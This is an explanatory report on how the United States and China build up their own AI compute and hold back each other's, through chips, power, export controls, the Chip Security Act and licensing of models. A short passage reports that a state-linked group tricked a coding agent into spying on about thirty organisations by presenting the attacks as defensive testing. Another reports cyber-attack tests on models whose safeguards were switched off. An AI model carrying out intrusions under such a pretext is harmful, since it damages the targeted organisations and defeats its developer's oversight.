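# How rival states build up their own AI power and hold back each other's

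## What AI power consists of and how a rival can act on it

AI power is a state's ability to train, run and use advanced artificial intelligence. It depends on AI chips, electricity, cooling water, data, skilled people and trained models. The United States and China are far ahead of other states. American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and companies and governments worldwide will put almost $1 trillion into data centres.

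A government can improve its position by adding to its own capacity, such as by building power stations or recruiting foreign researchers. It can also reduce a rival's capacity through sabotage or export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or require a licence for it. Both kinds of action are levers. Using a lever changes what the rival does next, so the final effect can be smaller than the initial one, or even the opposite. For example, a chip ban that leaves a rival short this year may also persuade it to build its own chip factories.

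The size of the United States' lead over China in compute, the computing capacity available for training and running AI models, depends on what is counted. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which excludes smuggled chips and machines that these companies rent abroad. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Segal at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives the United States about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI clusters as of May 2025 and China 15 per cent, nearly three times China's share by ownership.

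In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), Timothy Clancy, of a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Asmeret Naugle, of Sandia National Laboratories, tried to draw the whole contest as one diagram. They used system dynamics, the study of how causes feed back on themselves. The diagram is easier to understand once one knows how slowly each input grows and who supplies it.

### The inputs and their delays

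An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. The wait for more of them depends on how many a buyer wants. A laboratory that needs a few hundred can rent them within days, whereas one that needs tens of millions has to wait for somebody to build a factory. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a rough ladder, with the level of investment in compute at which each step becomes the main obstacle:

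| Step | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

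Individual projects differ widely from these figures. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks by satellite take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), written for the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives only about two years for a new chip factory. Epoch AI's longer figure includes permits and other work before construction.

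Few firms can supply any of this. Chip-making has several chokepoints, which are stages of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that an AI chip needs beside its processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea hold roughly 85 per cent of the market and Micron of the United States holds the rest, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Processors are graded in nanometres, with a smaller number meaning a denser chip. Taiwan's TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for processors below 7 nanometres as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for processors at 7 nanometres.

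China has the advantage further up the supply chain. Rhodium Group finds that it is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals and produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is used in the optical fibre that links AI servers. Opening a rare-earth mine outside China takes around eight years. Neither superpower controls helium, which chip factories need for cooling and cannot replace. Spencer and Singh note that Qatar supplied about a third of it until war damaged its plants in 2026.

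Rhodium Group judges that electricity is now the tightest limit on new data centres outside China. Spencer and Singh put the wait at two to three years for transformers, around five for gas turbines, and five to ten in many places for a grid connection. According to IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years and a data centre 1 to 3, so a developer can finish a building years before power reaches it. Turbines are also a chokepoint because Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Heavy control more than 70 per cent of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*.

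China has enough electricity to expand its AI computing but too few chips. Rhodium Group estimates that in 2030 it will have enough electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than double the projected US capacity. Huawei's servers need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so with them the electricity would support the equivalent of roughly 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match total US compute if China could get enough chips to fill the data centres.

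Cooling water is supplied locally, so no country can control the world's supply. Racks that draw more than about 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and Clancy and Naugle take 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour as the average water use for specialised AI data centres. At that rate, the 751-megawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana would use about 11 million litres a day at full load. How soon a site can get more water depends on its river basin and its neighbours. Clancy and Naugle include water in the diagram but don't estimate its delay.

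Data is probably the least concentrated input, and gathering more is faster than building a power line. In Clancy and Naugle's sample, the median notable model of 2025 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. (Their tables label the unit as computing operations, but the size fits tokens.) Estimates they cite put the world's text, images, audio and video at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Good data is much scarcer, and an adversary can poison it.

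Skilled people take years to train, but a rival can hire them away much faster. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. Clancy and Naugle point out that few people can design frontier models (the most advanced of their day), that many more technicians keep data centres running and fit AI into industry and government, and that there are no good statistics on these technicians.

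Trained models are a product of all the other inputs, but they are also an input themselves, because a state can use a model it didn't train. Training one takes weeks or months once the machines are in place. The median run in Clancy and Naugle's 2025 sample lasted 1,572 hours, about nine weeks, up from 347 hours in 2023. The 2025 figure is based on only 13 models, so the trend is uncertain. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe 3, by Segal's count. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's data, shows the United States and China with nearly all of the compute used for frontier models. Open-weight models reduce this concentration. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models, and nobody can withdraw them after release.

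### Stocks, flows and investment that arrives late

A stock is the quantity of something that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the rate at which something adds to it or drains it. Chip makers had delivered a stock of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The flow is the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

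If a state's purchases of compute grow 2.5-fold a year and none of its chips wear out, 60 per cent of the compute it owns will have arrived in the last twelve months. If it loses its suppliers for a year, it will therefore end that year with only 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. Export controls restrict the supply of new chips in this way but leave installed chips alone, whereas a missile that hits a data centre can destroy installed chips.

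The smallest unit in Clancy and Naugle's diagram is a cabinet of 32 H100 chips. Cabinets fill data centres, and the data centres add up to a national total. By their arithmetic, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, with the equivalent of about 476,000 H100s, would hold some 14,900 cabinets and yield 1.9 zettaFLOPS, or 1.9 × 10²¹ operations a second. Much of the national total is nominal. Clancy and Naugle assume that training chips run 80 per cent of the time and, because memory lags behind the processors, deliver a tenth of their rated speed, so a site used only for training would deliver 8 per cent of its nominal capacity. When they tested these assumptions on real training runs, their estimates were between 0.69 and 1.76 times the reported hours, with a median of 0.96, which is decent agreement for such a rough method.

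Arrows then connect the inputs to one another, forming feedback loops, which are chains of effects that return to their starting point. More compute makes AI more capable and more widely used, which raises the demand for compute. This is a reinforcing loop, because it enlarges the first change. Eventually demand exceeds the supply of one of the inputs, and the shortage slows growth, which creates a balancing loop that shrinks the first change. The shortage also prompts investment, but until new capacity arrives, it holds growth down and may drive customers away for good. If the capacity arrives in time, growth resumes until the next shortage. Specialists call this pattern growth and underinvestment.

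The memory market has followed this pattern closely since 2024. Spencer and Singh report that prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks. Manufacturers began to build factories, but these will not end the shortage before late 2027. PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky high DRAM prices could run past 2028* cites a forecast that supply will grow by 23 per cent in 2026 and demand by 35 per cent, and notes that a nearly $10 billion Micron plant in Japan will ship nothing until the second half of 2028. Some of the slowness is deliberate. The market research firm IDC (2026) describes producers who put profitability ahead of volume, which is understandable because a factory ordered during a shortage may open during a glut.

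Because the delays differ, a state can have plenty of one input and be short of another. American developers can have chips but no grid connection. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 480 per megawatt, compared with about 1,000 at xAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, based on figures in Clancy and Naugle's supplement. China can supply the extra power but has much more trouble making the extra chips. A rival could do more damage to either country by attacking an input that is already scarce, especially one that has few suppliers and takes years to replace. It would gain little by attacking an input the country has in surplus.

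Epoch AI expects the delays to slow everyone's growth in compute. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The largest construction sites show no sign of this slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, the forecast concerns a laboratory's total compute, and a single site is a poor measure of that.

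### What a rival's gain sets off

The diagram so far leaves out other states. Clancy and Naugle next add foreign supply. A state that reaches its limits at home can rent data centres abroad, use foreign models and recruit foreign workers. This prolongs growth, which they expect to follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then flattening as resources run short. It also creates dependence, which they propose to measure by dividing the compute a state controls independently by all the compute it uses. A state that rents half its compute from abroad scores 0.5, and a foreign government could cut off that half.

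When a rival's compute grows, a government that measures itself against that rival perceives a larger threat, and it can respond in two ways. It can direct more electricity, water, workers and money to AI at home. The rival then feels threatened and does the same, creating a reinforcing loop that becomes an arms race. Or the government can target the rival's inputs. In Clancy and Naugle's model, each state can enlarge the supply of its own inputs and degrade the supply of its adversary's, so both have the same options.

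A state can degrade a rival's AI power by means ranging from export controls to drones, which Iran used against Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Clancy and Naugle also raise the possibility that an adversary could stir up local resentment of data centres and the power and water projects that serve them, but they offer no case of a state doing so. Such resentment exists without foreign help. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed, according to figures that Spencer and Singh cite.

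The effects of a successful blow are harder to trace. The rival has less compute, so the attacker feels safer and has less reason to continue, which makes a balancing loop. But the rival now faces a threat too, and it may retaliate. It may also turn to substitution, replacing the denied input with a domestic product, another supplier or a more efficient method, and end up less vulnerable than before. The arrows in the diagram allow for all these effects but don't show their relative sizes.

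Clancy and Naugle acknowledge that their model is qualitative and that they have not run a simulation. They leave a quantitative version to later work. Some of the numbers in their supplement are placeholders. For example, they assume that five frontier models add up to a new generation of AI, and they call this number arbitrary.

A more serious problem is that the diagram equates national power with total compute. (The measures Clancy and Naugle propose also include the number of frontier models a state has.) Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in 2021 that this kind of accounting can mislead, because a major technology changes what power consists of. Industrialisation made some resources and skills far more valuable, and the states that could adapt to it gained most. On this view, a country with fewer chips could gain more from AI by reorganising its factories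 and offices around it. China's government has taken a similar approach, setting a target of 70 per cent penetration for AI agents, applications and devices across the economy by 2027.

The model also leaves out large gains in efficiency. According to Spencer and Singh, the energy that an AI task consumes has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A count in zettaFLOPS measures only the growth in raw capacity. The omission probably makes denial, the policy of keeping an input out of a rival's hands, look more effective than it is, since a state that cannot buy chips can recover part of the loss by getting more out of the chips it has.

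### The ratio and the gap

Even with every loop removed, it is not obvious which lever is better. Take a state with 100 units of compute and a rival with 50. The state can raise its own by 20 per cent or cut the rival's by 20 per cent, and the rival may or may not respond:

| | State | Rival | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 50 |
| State builds 20% more | 120 | 50 | 2.4 | 70 |
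| State cuts rival by 20% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 60 |
| State builds, rival builds 20% too | 120 | 60 | 2.0 | 60 |
| State cuts, rival replaces the loss | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 50 |

When a leading state can either increase its own compute or cut its rival's by the same percentage, cutting raises the ratio between them more, but building widens the gap more. For any fraction *p*, cutting multiplies the ratio by 1/(1 − *p*), which is always more than the 1 + *p* that building gives. Building adds *p* times the leader's compute to the gap, while cutting adds only *p* times the rival's, which is less because the leader has more compute.

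The larger a state's lead, the less it widens the gap by cutting its rival's compute. Epoch AI puts the United States' share of compute at 72 per cent and China's at 10, a gap of 62 points. The United States would widen that gap to about 76 points by building a fifth more compute, but only to 64 by cutting China's by a fifth. The ratio between the two would rise from 7.2 to 8.6 in the first case and to 9 in the second.

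A state that is behind closes more of the gap, in both absolute and relative terms, by cutting the leader's compute than by expanding its own by the same percentage. If the leader has 100 units and the rival has 50, the rival can build 20 per cent more and reduce the gap to 40 units and the ratio to 1.67. Disabling 20 per cent of the leader's compute would reduce them to 30 and 1.6. On this arithmetic, the weaker side has the stronger motive for sabotage, but equal percentages may not cost the same, and the calculation leaves out how the leader would respond.

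The number a government should care about depends on how AI is being used. The ratio seems right where the two sides' systems work directly against each other, as in cyberattack and defence. The gap is a better guide to how much extra work the leader can get done, or how many foreign customers it can serve. In some cases only a threshold matters. If a dangerous model takes 45 units to train, cutting the rival from 50 to 40 prevents it from training one, but building up to 120 at home does not affect whether it can.

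Governments and their advisers have drawn five policies from this. Supporters of denial would withhold chips and models because they think the rival cannot soon replace them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200 chips sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Others would outbuild the rival but keep selling to it, so that it stays a customer and has less reason to develop its own industry. A state subject to denial may choose self-reliance and counter-pressure, making what it can no longer buy and restricting supply at the chokepoints it controls. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. Advocates of mutual restraint want both sides to hold back because they fear that a race will leave neither time to be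 careful.

Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether denial reduces a rival's compute and the quality of its models, whether it speeds up the rival's own industry, which side loses more when both cut supplies, which side gains skilled researchers, and whether a larger lead allows caution or provokes haste.

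## The case for denying a rival chips and models

For years the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips and sold it much of the older technology. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave up this approach in a speech in September 2022. He called it a "sliding scale" and said the United States now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced processors and memory (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who had worked on export controls, called the speech a "transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

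A sliding scale lets the buyer move up a generation whenever the seller does, while a fixed limit widens the gap each time the seller's chips improve. Sullivan also said that the controls imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, which he took as evidence that export controls could wear an adversary down as well as guard secrets. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted the sale of AI chips to China.

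Sullivan supported building at home as well as denying technology to rivals. In the same speech, he praised $52 billion of new spending on American chip-making and called for easier immigration for scientists. Most supporters of denial want both, and they disagree with their critics about whether to keep selling to the rival while also building.

### Why supporters of denial choose compute

Compute is much easier to keep in one place than an algorithm, which can cross a border in a published paper or in somebody's head. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models. Training runs need large sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Few companies make the chips, so governments can exclude a buyer. And officials can count operations, which gives them a rough measure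 of what a buyer could train.

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, applied this reasoning to China in testimony to the US Senate. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) grants that China has excellent engineers, ample energy, good AI companies and a government able to mobilise money, but argues that it lacks compute, so the United States can hold it back by limiting its access to compute. He cites estimates from the Council on Foreign Relations and the Institute for Progress that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips is their main constraint.

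Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that chip controls still matter even though better methods let laboratories do more with fewer chips. He made the case in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply. He argued that companies spend the savings from efficiency on training smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much. If both sides learn the same methods, the side with more chips stays ahead. Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought that well-enforced export controls would decide whether China could get them. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain commercially from such controls, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument depends on the leader learning a rival's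 methods about as fast as the rival learns the leader's.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, bases his case more on China's intentions. The committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* describes its earlier report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, as an account of how China uses legal and illegal means to build its own chip industry. On this view, China treats each purchase as a step towards doing without American suppliers, so selling to it won't keep it dependent for long.

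Feith also disputes the claim that controls push China into self-sufficiency. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so Feith argues that it would pursue its own chips in any case. This is a good reason to doubt that controls caused the policy, but they may still have affected its speed and how many Chinese firms buy Chinese chips. Feith thinks that loosening the controls would subsidise China's industry, because they deny it time, tools and know-how.

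Feith's best example of a control that worked is the one on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. American coordination with the Dutch government since 2019 has helped keep the machines out of China and, in Feith's view, has kept China from making the most advanced chips at scale. Feith also counts Chinese complaints and widespread smuggling as signs of "a policy that is biting", but these are weaker evidence. Smuggling shows that the chips are valuable and hard to buy legally, but it also means that some of them reach China.

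Many supporters also hope that a lead would give American laboratories time to make AI safe, a claim that needs evidence of its own.

### How the controls work

The limit on chips uses a score called total processing performance. Officials take the trillions of operations a chip can do each second and multiply by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles. A typical AI chip does about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so both give about the same score and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format. A score of 4,800 or more puts a data-centre chip under the strictest control. Nvidia's rated speeds give these results:

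| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | Score | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.49 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.3 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 |

The limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022 while Nvidia's best chips have moved further above it, much as Sullivan's speech implied.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and deliberately kept its score under the limits in the rules. The rules also have a lower band, which starts at 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and officials added it so that a buyer could not simply combine many small, efficient chips. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also enters the lower band if its density reaches 3.2. The H20 scores below 2,400 and has a density of about 2.9, so it falls outside the band.

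The score measures arithmetic but not memory. How fast a chip runs a trained model often depends more on how quickly it can fetch data from memory, and the H20 does this faster than the original H100. Feith points out that the H20's memory makes it useful for large-scale deployment. A chip far below the limit can therefore still serve many users. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 for similar reasons, but reversed the decision in July.

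Controls on finished chips would soon achieve little if China could make equivalent ones, so the United States also restricts chip-making machines and high-bandwidth memory. Feith thinks equipment may matter most, because a machine can go on making chips for years. But the equipment controls have large gaps. China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American firms that export from other countries.

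The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which most controlled exports need a licence. A listed company can buy through a subsidiary with another name, so in 2025 the department tried to cover any foreign firm at least half owned by a listed one. It shelved this Affiliates Rule after China threatened retaliation. Feith complains that the department is on course to add fewer names in 2026 than in any year for a decade.

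Export controls that covered only goods leaving the United States would not stop a Taiwanese factory from selling chips to China. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan using American machines and software, so it needs an American licence for chips that the rule covers. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that practically every high-end chip has some connection to the United States, and that China has no equivalent of its own.

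A company that ignores the rule risks losing the American tools it uses. The rule is probably the most powerful part of the system, but it depends on American suppliers being hard to replace.

### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links and added the density test, so the controls covered both chips. Ansari quotes a description of the two sets of controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chip-making equipment, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List.

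A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, went much further. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that treated groups of countries differently. Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

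Replacing the diffusion rule took eighteen months, and the delay seems to have left a gap in the controls. Since 2022 the controls had covered Chinese companies both inside and outside China. Feith explains that the diffusion rule absorbed those provisions, so when officials stopped enforcing it, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips that its parent could not. On 31 May 2026 the bureau stated that such sales needed a licence. By the time it formally replaced the rule, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

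Meanwhile the administration was loosening restrictions on direct sales. It allowed sales of the H20 chip in July 2025 and the H200 in December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licences for advanced chips.

### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent one in a foreign data centre, without the chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim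 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), although some reports said it took effect immediately.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions, and the exporter must report those shipments. The rule also restored earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries.

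Under a separate provision, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau sets the threshold at a combined score of 12 million. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, or about 24 of the 32-chip cabinets in Clancy and Naugle's model. That is less than 1% of the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site.

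Operators can't easily avoid the licence requirement by splitting a cluster, because the bureau counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. They also can't import chips for a permitted customer and switch to a Chinese one later, because the requirement covers changes of use. Data centres that already supplied such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions".

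The licence requirement exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department says do not pose the same threat. The exemption could be hard to police because Alibaba, a retailer, and ByteDance, a social media company, also train large AI models. An operator would have to know what its customer was doing with the chips. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested such methods against customers who disguise their work. It would presumably be even harder to distinguish a system that recommends products from one that trains a chatbot.

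The rule also narrows a gap that Feith had warned about in June by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. It formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Moolenaar welcomed the rule as proof "that America is serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes". The government was not fully united behind it. The bureau's announcement attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations inferred that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted by AsiaOne, expected the rule to affect China much more than adding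 one company to the Entity List would.

### The Chip Security Act

All these controls depend on chips staying where the exporter sent them, but Ansari notes that they include no way to check this after the sale. The Chip Security Act would require one. The version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic inspections, according to the bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

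A chip's response time can also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, a reply that fast would rule out mainland China. A slow reply would prove much less, since a poor connection could also cause it.

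Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly criticizes the bill for not requiring the inspections to be random. An operator who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the racks or move incriminating equipment away.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee sent the Chip Security Act forward on 26 March, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), but accounts of the vote conflict. The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, reports in *UNANIMOUS* that the committee passed it by 42 votes to none, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, which is not counted. Both may be right, because committees sometimes take a voice vote and record members' votes later. The committee's vote did not pass the bill through the House.

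Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July the bill was due to join two others in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chip-making equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures in early December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

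The defense bill text that a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes chip tracking, a role for Congress in chip exports and a softened MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore not law on that date, though its main idea was close to passing. McGuire told them that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would go beyond the November rule, which restricts renting by controlling the shipment and use of the hardware.

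### Denying models

A rival that can use an American model does not need the chips that trained it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that a group it attributed to the Chinese state was using Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had tricked the agent into treating the attacks as defensive testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

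The diffusion rule included the first American control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The control covered only certain advanced models whose developers kept the weights private, since nobody can withdraw published weights. Officials never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted models by another route, sending Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models. This covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as customers abroad. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the licence requirement with the models' skill at cyberattack. Anthropic had announced that a preview version of its best model had, unaided, found serious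 security flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. The letter came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The episode showed that the government could withdraw a model within days, far faster than a chip ban can reduce a rival's compute. The withdrawal was also indiscriminate, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such countries should arrange guarantees and alternatives. A chip exporter can check a limited number of large buyers, but the developer of a popular model would have to check every user.

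Denial of this kind gains little if the rival has an equally good model. In July 2026 the leading American models were still worth withholding, at least for their ability in cyberattack. That month British and American government testers compared leading closed models with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full takeover, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have got the same results.

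A rival can also use a model to train a copy. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. The developer never obtains the original's weights and still needs some compute, but it avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. Feith calls this "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and says that Chinese laboratories do it at scale. Distillation seriously weakens a policy of keeping compute scarce, because the leader's spending on chips ends up improving the rival's models.

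The American response was mild when Feith testified in June. The White House had described the problem in a public memo in April but had taken no action. Under the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the government would identify foreign actors who copy closed models and share information about them with the models' owners. The owners could then close the copiers' accounts, though a determined copier can open new ones. A licence requirement like the one in the June letter would block more copying but would also block legitimate foreign customers.

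### What the position predicts

The case for denial leads to several predictions that can be tested. Feith cites a forecast that Nvidia's best chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from between five and eight times. If the ratio shrinks instead, controls on equipment and memory are not holding China back as supporters expect. Supporters also expect Huawei's output of computing capacity to remain a small fraction of America's. A rise from 1 or 2 per cent to 10 per cent within a couple of years would be hard to reconcile with the claim that China can't soon replace what it has lost.

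If the case for denial is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as the best American ones use more compute, and efficiency gains should not close the gap, because American laboratories can adopt them too. A Chinese model that matched the leaders with far less compute would be evidence against this prediction, unless its developers had distilled it from an American model or trained it on smuggled or rented chips. Those exceptions are reasonable, but supporters could use them to explain away almost any result, so testing the prediction requires an estimate of how much compute and distillation went into the model.

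The November rule is a cleaner test. If it works, Chinese companies will rent a much smaller amount of advanced compute in Southeast Asia after 17 February 2027, without making up the difference elsewhere. The effect on models would come later, because chips already installed in China will keep running.

If Feith is right that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, allowing more American chips into the country should not reduce its investment in making its own chips. In that case, Chinese companies would probably use the imports to train better models and sell more cloud services abroad, while Beijing kept paying for chip factories. If the sales instead drew customers and money away from Huawei, supporters of denial would lose one of their main replies to those who want to keep selling.

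## The case for outbuilding a rival and selling to it

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that American companies should keep selling AI chips to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended such sales in July 2025. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, has since made the case at greater length. All four want the United States to stay ahead by growing faster than China while still selling to Chinese companies. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this policy, and ITIF's donors include corporations.

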